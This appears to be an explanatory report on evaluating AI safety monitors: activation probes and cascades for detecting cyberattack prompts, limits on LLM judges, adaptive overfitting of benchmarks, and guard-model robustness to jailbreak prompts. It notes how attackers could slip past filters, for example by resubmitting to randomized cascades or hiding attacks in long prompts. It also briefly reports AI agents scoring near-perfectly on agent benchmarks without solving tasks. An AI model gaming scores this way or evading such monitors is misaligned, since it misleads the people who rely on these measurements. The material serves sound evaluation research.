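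Kramár and colleagues tested a variant of the rolling-window probe that had a weighted error of 2.50 percent, lower than Flash Lite's but higher than those of Flash and Pro. This contradicts their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models they tested. Small differences like this one are uncertain in any case, because the error bars are wide. Each probe was the best of 100 training runs, as measured on the development set, and another 100 runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse one. In simulated repeats of this selection, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time, but it beat the variant only 48 percent of the time.

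The comparison with language models also depends on how much weight each type of error gets. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe had a lower weighted error (0.88 percent) than Pro (0.94 percent) or Flash (1.32 percent). This is partly because a probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the new weights, whereas the prompted models returned only a verdict. Under these weights, even the plain attention probe scored 0.94 percent, although it missed 92 percent of long attacks. A company worried about long prompts would need to check the miss rate on long attacks separately.

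Training on long prompts was the other way to catch long attacks. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on them from 88 to 1.3 percent, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips. A company that trains one probe and runs it on millions of prompts might accept the extra cost. It is harder to justify while researchers are still comparing designs, because every design they try incurs it. Kramár and colleagues tested about 2,500 in one automated search.

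### Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, which suggests using both. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and two thresholds determine what happens next:

1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as an attack.
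3. If the score is in between, the system asks the language model and follows its verdict.

A cascade can be cheaper and more accurate than the language model alone. The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 prompts and treats all errors as equally bad.

| Probe score | Prompts | Probe's errors | Language model's errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 4 | 6 | Probe |
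| Middle | 80 | 25 | 10 | Language model |
| High | 20 | 1 | 2 | Probe |

The probe alone makes 30 errors and the language model alone makes 18. The cascade makes 15 and uses the language model on only 80 prompts. Sending the language model more prompts would take more compute and produce more errors.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as attacks. At each step they choose the end that adds the least error, or removes the most, per call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest error available at each price. A system could reach a price between two points on the curve by choosing randomly between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt. That would be risky in a misuse filter, because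 an attacker could resubmit the same request until the system let it through. The cascade with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

The best cascade using Flash as its language model sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Cascades with Flash also did better than cascades with Pro at every price, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning tokens.

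The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars of most cascades overlap. The researchers also drew the cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best cascade look slightly better than it is. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter.

The saving is large, but its exact size is unclear. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8 percent of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. Sending about 3 percent, the share an appendix gives for the best setting, would cost about a thirtieth as much. To reach a fiftieth, the cascade must send Flash either fewer prompts than this or shorter ones than average.

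### Probes for high-stakes conversations

An earlier study found a similar trade-off between compute and accuracy on a different task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The training examples were synthetic. GPT-4o labelled the six test sets, which came from other sources, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

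The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed about a millionth of the compute, again assuming that the activations are already available. They did less well at the low false positive rates that automatic blocking requires. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

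Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so the experiment doesn't show that probes make better use of new labels. But it suggests that someone with a modest budget should consider labelling a few dozen real cases before paying for a larger model.

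Plain attention probes performed well in this study, and rolling-window probes did worse on most test sets. The reverse happened with Gemini on long prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. A cyberattack request hidden in a code repository, by contrast, may take up only a few lines.

Their cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the probe's and the language model's scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending only the 40 percent of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as sending all of them. The cascade did not beat the best language model's top score, but it came close with much less compute. The routing rule suits these test sets because half of the conversations in each were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests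 are rare, the median case is clearly harmless, so the rule would send easy cases to the language model. The Gemini cascade avoids this problem by using two adjustable thresholds.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Computing is often cheaper than human expertise, so evaluators hope that automated judges will reduce the number of cases people have to label. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider an evaluator who estimates how often a model behaves well using a small random sample of human labels and unlimited verdicts from a judge. Both the labels and the verdicts are pass or fail.

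The evaluator could use the human labels alone. Alternatively, the evaluator can calculate the pass rate according to the judge and then correct it by the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled cases + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled cases

Verdicts count as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues analyse a version that, like the PPI++ method in Fiedler's comparison, gives a poor judge little weight. They proved that no other unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can do better with the same information. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the share of human labels still needed for the same precision is

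1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. If ρ² is 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many labels.

The main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with humans at least half the time, but no more often than the model behaves well, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model gives 900 safe and 100 unsafe responses, and a judge flags all 100 unsafe ones along with 100 safe ones. The judge agrees with humans on 90 percent of responses, and 90 percent of the responses are safe, so the theorem applies. Every response the judge passed is safe, but only half of the flagged ones are unsafe, and the evaluator needs human labels to find that out. The variance of a single human verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the judge's verdict is known, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5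 = 0.05, all of it from the flagged fifth of the responses. The evaluator therefore needs 0.05/0.09, or 56 percent, as many human labels as without the judge. If unsafe responses were rarer and the judge still flagged one safe response for each unsafe one, this share would be closer to 50 percent but always above it.

Agreement with humans has the same weakness as accuracy. In this example, a judge that passed every response would also agree with humans 90 percent of the time, but it wouldn't save any human labels.

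Dorner and colleagues were mainly concerned with new models that are more capable than any available judge. In safety testing, their theorem can apply even when the judge is the more capable model. For example, it applies when a chatbot gives safe responses 99 percent of the time and the judge agrees with humans 98 percent of the time. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a judge must be very accurate to help measure a rare fault.

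The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, using it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. For a model that is unsafe 30 percent of the time and a judge that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the maximum is a factor of six. The actual reduction may be much smaller. If that judge were wrong equally often on safe and unsafe responses, the factor would be only about 2.5.

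Experiments on existing benchmarks gave similar results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, pass/fail verdicts from a judge doubled the value of human labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, judges came close to doubling that value in some cases but never did. Judges did somewhat better on MMLU when they gave probabilities instead of verdicts. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than doubled the value of the labels when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5 percent less accurate.

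Evaluators can do better than the theorem allows if its assumptions don't hold. For example, checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, or there may be enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the cases into groups and correcting the judge separately in each can also help, since a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics. In the MMLU experiments, this grouping rarely made much difference. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, using its judgments did not double the value of the labels on any of the 57 subjects.

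An evaluator can also use what is already known about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. The theorem assumes that the evaluator learns about the judge only from the current sample, so reliable estimates of its error rates from earlier work could save more labels than the theorem allows. But the labels behind those estimates also cost money, and the estimates help only if the judge's error rates are about the same on the new model.

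## How repeated testing on one benchmark produces overfitting

Labelled cases are expensive, so evaluators reuse them many times. Someone tuning a judge might test one set of instructions, look at the score, change the wording and test again on the same cases. An automated search can do this thousands of times, as Google's did for the Gemini probes. Eventually the best score is partly due to luck with those cases, so it will fall on new cases even if they are no harder.

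This is adaptive overfitting, which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define as the overfitting that results from reusing a test set. Its size is

score on the reused cases − expected score on fresh cases from the same source.

The fresh cases must come from the same source because distribution shift can also lower a score, even for a method that nobody tuned.

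An untuned method can score above or below its expected level by luck, but these differences average out to zero. When an evaluator keeps whichever version scored best, the choice favors versions with lucky scores, so the chosen version's score is on average above its expected level.

### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 variants of a judge on the same 200 independent cases, and every variant is useless, giving the right verdict half of the time. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score close to 59 percent. On fresh cases it will score about 50 percent, so picking the highest scorer is enough to overfit by 9 points.

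The gap is smaller if the variants resemble each other. Ten wordings of the same instruction will probably produce the same verdict on most cases, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.75, the expected gap would be about 4.4 points.

Evaluators can also calculate a limit on the gap without knowing how good or how similar the variants are. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single variant, chosen in advance and tested on n independent cases:

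P(the score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With k variants, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate chances. This is the union bound, and it gives

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the limit that holds with 95 percent confidence:

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n).

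For 100 variants and 200 cases, the bound is √(8.29 / 400), or about 14 points. It is larger than the average gap of 9 points because it also covers unusually lucky results.

The number of variants affects the limit much less than the number of cases does. With 200 cases, the limit is 9.6 points for one variant, 14 points for 100 variants and 18 points for 10,000. With 2,000 cases, the limit for 100 variants falls to 4.6 points.

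### Repeated runs are not independent cases

A benchmark can have far fewer independent cases than it seems to. An evaluator with 10 target systems might run each variant 20 times on every target and count 200 results. If a variant always succeeds on some targets and always fails on others, the repeated runs add no information, and the benchmark has only 10 independent cases. The best of 100 useless variants would then score 87.5 percent on average, and the union bound would give a limit of 64 points.

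Usually the runs agree only partly. A standard approximation is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per target and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same target. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 19 independent cases, and the best useless variant would score about 78 percent.

Recall has a similar problem, because it depends only on the harmful cases. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, of which 50 are harmful, and each of 100 variants truly catches 80 percent of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the best variant on the benchmark will appear to catch about 93 percent.

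### Using each score to design the next test

The union bound above assumes that the evaluator writes all the variants before seeing any scores. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, contrast this with adaptive analysis, in which the experimenter sees how earlier models did on the test set before designing the next one. Most tuning is adaptive, so the bound does not cover it.

This is because the bound must cover every variant the evaluator might have tested, including those that other scores would have prompted. On 200 cases, a score can take 201 values, so the second variant could be any of 201, depending on the first score, and the third could be any of 201². The tenth could be any of about 5 × 10²⁰. A bound that covers all of these is 36 points wide for the tenth variant alone.

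A wide bound doesn't prove that overfitting will happen, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple procedure that produces a lot of it:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep those that score at least 50 percent.
3. Answer each case by a majority vote of the sets kept.

Each set of answers that was kept matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate average scores on 200 cases. On fresh cases, every average would be 50 percent.

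| Random variants tested | Best single variant | Vote of those scoring at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 59% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 89% |

The gap grows roughly with √(log k / n) for a list fixed in advance, but the vote makes it grow with √(k / n) until the score approaches 100 percent. An evaluator wouldn't deliberately use random judges, but might test many judge prompts, combine the best into a panel, and report the panel's score on the same cases. This would inflate the score in the same way.

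Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a large holdout set is not enough to prevent overfitting. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in the training set, then used the holdout set to confirm each correlation. About 500 attributes should pass this check by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of the attributes that passed was right over 63 percent of the time on the holdout set.

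A classifier chosen in advance could not have reached that score by luck, because the standard deviation on 10,000 cases is only half a percentage point. By the union bound, a list of classifiers fixed in advance would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ entries before one was likely to score that high. The analyst reached it because checking every attribute amounted to querying the holdout set 10,000 times.

### The reusable holdout

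One solution is to reveal less about the holdout set. The method that Dwork and colleagues propose, Thresholdout, has a fixed budget and does the following for each candidate:

1. It calculates the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
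4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold for "close" is also slightly random. The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much an answer can reveal about any one case. An analyst whose training scores are accurate learns almost nothing about the holdout set, so the set stays useful for a very large number of tests.

With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-data experiment. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout. However, the formal guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. Even with a budget of one, their theorem requires over 5 million holdout cases for 100 tests with an error of at most 5 points and 95 percent confidence.

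### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning contests, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and the leaderboard records the team's best score so far.
2. The Ladder scores each new submission on the holdout set.
3. If the new score beats the recorded one by more than the step size, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, then records and displays it.
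4. Otherwise, it displays the old score again.

Suppose the recorded score is 70 percent. A submission that scores 71 percent gets the reply "70". One that scores 74.5 percent gets "74", and 74 becomes the new record. A later submission that scores 75.5 percent also gets "74", so the team can't tell whether that submission was slightly better or much worse.

This greatly reduces the number of possible histories. With 2-point steps, the displayed score can rise only about 50 times, however many submissions a team makes, and after every other submission the team sees the same score as before. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the displayed best score is at most proportional to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), and that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

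The Ladder also has a version that sets its own step size, because a fixed one is hard to choose. A new submission must beat the record by s/√n, where n is the number of test cases and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference between the new submission and the record holder. Related submissions tend to fail on the same cases, which makes s small and lets the Ladder recognise smaller improvements.

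Blum and Hardt tested this version of the Ladder with random submissions and majority voting on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant.

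Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ran a similar attack on a reused test set that returned numerical scores. The attacker's apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24 units of prediction loss, almost twice the limit of 1.64 that their theorem gives for a fixed class of models. The gap stayed below that limit when they used a Ladder, rounded the scores, used a fresh random subset each time, or released the score only once.

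The Ladder is less effective when participants can get around its record of their past scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five colleagues tuning the same judge would have this problem if the Ladder kept a separate record for each of them and they shared their results.

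### Image benchmarks and Kaggle contests

Two studies from 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting from repeated testing in practice, although in theory years of testing on the same benchmark could make its scores meaningless.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They collected new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

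They divide such a drop into three parts:

- adaptive overfitting to the old test set
- a difference in difficulty between the old and new sets
- random sampling error in the new set.

Sampling error was only about 1 point. Comparing many models helped separate the other two causes. The better models dropped less, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made later models drop more, because they came out of a longer period of tuning on the same test set. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older one fell from 88.5 to 77.5 percent. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed.

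The new images were probably harder than the originals. When Recht and colleagues selected ImageNet pictures that more of their paid labellers had matched to the class, average accuracy was 2 points above that on the original set, rather than 12 points below. But their experiment could not rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by the same amount. Ruling that out would require fresh cases from exactly the same source.

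Kaggle randomly divides each contest's test set into a public part, which determines the scores that teams see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found that public and private scores were usually very close. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy. The differences were often larger than chance would explain, especially for the top submissions, so there may have been some overfitting. But it had little practical effect.

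The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this deeply surprising, but the size of the test sets partly explains it. The accuracy contest with the most submissions (35,247) had 249,344 public test cases. With a test set that large, picking the best of 35,247 random submissions would inflate the score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

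The exceptions are more relevant to safety evaluation. Besides one contest whose public and private parts were not comparable, two accuracy contests had large gaps between public and private scores among their top submissions. One had a public test set of 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated both contests as outliers because their test sets were effectively so small.

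### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each of eight model designs per task, they drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They picked one combination by its score on a development set and one by its score on the test set, then compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data.

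Choosing on the test set raised the average score by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in total. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and task, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

When one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 designs overtook at least one rival. When all the designs were tuned on the test set, only 2 did, and both passed a rival that was nearly equal. The inflation in scores was therefore small and fairly uniform, but large enough to make rankings misleading when only one design benefited.

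This experiment measures overfitting from selection but not from adaptivity, because random search ignores earlier scores when it picks the next settings. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptive search could overfit more. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed earlier tuning studies and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60 percent of runs. It was usually mild in the rest, but tuning sometimes chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

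### Research agents and 32-token prompts

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation for these mild results in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the strategy they settle on is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the quirks of the test cases.

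They tested this with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier work. They used eight datasets, covering tasks from classifying census records to training small language models. The experiment had three stages:

1. An "explorer" agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model. It could see the model's score on the development set but not the cases themselves.
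2. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A fresh "reproducer" agent received the summary and the training data, but no access to the development set, and tried to build an equally good model.

All the agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers repeated the last two stages for each of the 41 models that had set a new best score. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers matched 38 of them. With no summary, they did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information. In a separate test on language modelling, the summary still worked at 16 tokens but not at 8.

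A match meant a score no more than 5 percent worse in relative terms. For a classifier with 94 percent accuracy, that allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, so a strategy could pass despite a few points of overfitting. More direct evidence comes from a holdout set that no agent could use. The researchers scored the explorers' models on it, and on all eight datasets these scores stayed close to the development scores.

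In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder. Explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate a useful bound for adaptive tuning. Everything the explorer learns about the development set is in its record of "improved" and "not improved" replies. The first reply is always "improved", because there is nothing to beat. If the seventh improvement comes within 50 queries, the other six can fall in any of the remaining 49 positions, which gives about 14 million possible records. The union bound then covers one model for each record:

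ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / 2n),

where N is the number of possible records and δ is the permitted chance of error. Bertran and colleagues divide a total error chance of 5 percent equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 cases, the score is then accurate to within 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. For classification tasks, a sharper inequality narrowed the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual gaps between development and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

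A similar calculation for the 32-token summaries is much less useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 cases, it gives a bound of about 20 points, which applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The summaries support the explanation, but they don't guarantee the explorer's score. Both experiments also assume that Claude had not seen the development cases in training.

Finally, the researchers tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers open the development set, including the labels, and told them their sole objective was to maximise the score on it. They also shrank the development set for five of the datasets, in one case from 5,000 cases to 200. Of the 102 models that set a new best score under these conditions, 38 scored over 10 percent better, in relative terms, on the development set than on the holdout set. The agents had typically trained their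 models on the development cases.

The summaries did not preserve these gains. Reproducers with 128-token summaries scored lower than the explorer for all 38 overfitted models, but for only 6 of the other 64.

### What carries over to safety methods

The explanation should hold for some safety methods. On a benchmark of 37,660 independent answers, about the size of the Chinese-language test, picking the best of 100 guard models would inflate the winner's measured accuracy by at most about 0.6 points on average. Some improvements, such as the rolling window's effect on long attacks in the Gemini study, are also far too large to be due to luck.

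But many safety benchmarks lack the thousands of independent cases that most of the reassuring studies had. The following table applies the one-bit bound to smaller development sets, with the same 50 queries and seven improvements.

| Independent cases | Margin at first improvement | Margin at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
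| 200 | 11.9 points | 23.5 points |
| 50 | 23.7 points | 47.0 points |

These are worst-case limits, and the real gaps would probably be smaller. But a team that improved its judge from 70 to 85 percent on 200 cases could not use this bound to show that any of the improvement was real. The problem is worst for auditing tools, where each independent case is a whole model. With AuditBench's 12 development models, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 96 points.

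Overfitting to a safety benchmark is hard to fix because new labels are expensive. Developers of an image benchmark can add thousands of cheaply labelled photographs, but a safety evaluator may need experts to label each answer or someone to train another model organism. Labels from language models are cheaper, but tuning an evaluation method on them may fit it to the labelling models' mistakes.

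Automated search can overfit very little, as it did in the first two experiments, where the automated explorers made at most several hundred attempts on sets of 5,000 cases or more. But testing a new judge prompt on saved transcripts takes little compute, so a search might try 2,500 prompts on 200 cases. That is more than ten attempts per case, compared with fewer than one in those experiments, which gives an adaptive search far more opportunity to exploit chance patterns.

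A bigger difference is that people who tune safety methods usually look at the individual cases. If a judge wrongly passes a response about lock-picking, its developer may read the response and add a sentence about lock-picking to the judge's instructions. That might be a real improvement, or it might fix only that one case. An automated prompt writer that sees the judge's mistakes can make many such changes. Tuning a judge this way resembles the experiment in which the agents could open the development set, although the developer may not want to inflate the score.

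The finding that rankings survive tuning on the test set also depends on everyone tuning equally, which may not happen in safety comparisons. If researchers tune their new lie detector on a benchmark but run older detectors with default settings, the comparison resembles the one in which 18 of 40 designs overtook a rival.

None of these experiments covers the situation many safety evaluators are in, with a few hundred cases, adaptive tuning and no intention to cheat. Bertran and colleagues used large development sets when the agents saw only scores, and small ones only when the agents could also see the labels. Evaluators could adapt the study's summarising test to judges by shortening the tuned instructions to a sentence or two and checking how much of the improvement remains. A large loss would be a reason to suspect overfitting but wouldn't prove it, because a judge may need long instructions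 to apply a detailed policy.

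## Overfitting, contamination, harder tests and exploited scoring

Adaptive overfitting is only one reason why a method with a high benchmark score may do badly on new cases. The developer may have trained it on the benchmark's cases, the new cases may differ in kind, or the scoring may have rewarded something other than correct verdicts. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, new test cases give a more accurate score for a contaminated method, but they don't help a method that has never learned to recognise subtle requests.

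### Four causes of a misleading score

Adaptive overfitting comes from repeatedly tuning on the same cases, so the score falls on new cases, even ones of the same kind.

Contamination has the same symptom as overfitting but needs no tuning. A developer who has never run a benchmark may still have trained on copies of its prompts that circulate online. The direct evidence of contamination is a match between the benchmark and the training data. Overfitting and contamination overlap when a developer reads a case that the method got wrong and adds similar examples to the training data.

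In distribution shift, the old score was accurate for the old cases. The method keeps that score on fresh cases of the same kind and loses it only when the cases change. The new cases may be longer, subtler or harder, or their labellers may have defined "unsafe" differently.

A scoring flaw lets a method score well without doing the task. If the scoring program counts a missing verdict as "safe", a judge that often fails to answer will score well on harmless cases. Marking the outputs by hand will reveal this, but testing on fresh cases won't, because the same program scores them. Such flaws can make results misleading even without overfitting or contamination. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task.

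| Cause | Fresh cases of the same kind | Old outputs, marked correctly | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Score falls | No change | Many versions tried on few cases |
| Contamination | Score falls | No change | Matches in the training data |
| Distribution shift | Score holds | No change | Score falls when one feature of the cases changes |
| Exploited scoring | Score holds | Score falls | Empty or constant answers score well |

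Several causes can act at once, so a real result may not fit any single row.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0 percent on the public prompts and only 33.8 percent on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects overfitting or contamination, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination and that a distribution shift could also explain the gap.

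Some of the gaps come from the different mix of prompts in each set. The new set had 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while the public set had about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore do much better on the public set. Young's totals let us estimate each guard's accuracy on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

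| Guard model | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix accounts for essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, but almost none of Qwen3Guard's.

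Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap doesn't show that it is robust either. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones, so it was poor at telling them apart to begin with. Accuracy on the new set is a poor basis for choosing a guard, because one that flagged every prompt would have scored 93 percent. This weakens Young's suggestion that Granite-Guardian may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

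Contamination may explain the large drops of the three best guards. One reason to suspect it is that not every guard did worse on the new prompts. Another is how Alibaba built Qwen3Guard's training set of 1.19 million samples. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers collected example prompts for each kind of harm and had language models write more like them. The report's description of the data does not name the sources of the examples. If some came from public benchmarks, the training set would contain close copies of the test prompts.

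Choosing among versions by their scores is a less likely explanation. If a developer had written 10,000 versions in advance and kept the one that scored best on these 1,300 prompts, its score would be inflated by at most about 7 points, according to the union bound. Adaptive tuning could inflate the score more, but a drop of over 50 points would probably require the developer to have used the prompts directly.

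Choosing the mode by score raised one of Qwen3Guard's published results. The model's disputed verdicts count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode scored higher on each one. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The developers disclose this choice, and it is partly justified because the benchmarks follow different policies. A user could also pick the mode that suits a policy, but would have to do so before seeing the answers.

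The argument for distribution shift is that the new prompts differ in style from the public ones. Many public prompts ask bluntly for something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak. The new ones tend to sound like ordinary professional questions, such as a student's thesis question about how ransomware encrypts files and contacts its operators. Public prompts also vary greatly in difficulty. Across all the guards, error rates were 9 to 28 percent on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but 57 percent on jailbreaks collected from real users.

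Some of the new labels are debatable too. In one attack example, a customer requests a refund after missing the deadline because a grandmother had died. A guard trained to detect violence, crime and self-harm could reasonably allow this request, but the benchmark would count that as a miss.

The gap alone can't decide between these explanations, because the new prompts differ from the old ones in two ways at once: the guards can't have trained on them, and they are subtler. The control that would decide is a set of fresh prompts in the old style. Someone could follow JailbreakBench's procedure to write new blunt requests, keeping the same topics and the same share of harmless prompts. The explanations predict different results:

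- If Qwen3Guard scores about as well on the fresh blunt prompts as on the old ones, neither contamination nor overfitting explains the drop, and the style or the labels must.
- If it falls to around 34 percent, the old score depended on the old prompts.
- If it lands in between, both kinds of cause contributed.

About 300 fresh prompts would be enough to measure an accuracy of 91 percent to within about 3 points. Rewriting the old requests in the subtle style would not, on its own, show whether a guard had memorised the old wording, because a guard that was bad at subtle requests would also do worse.

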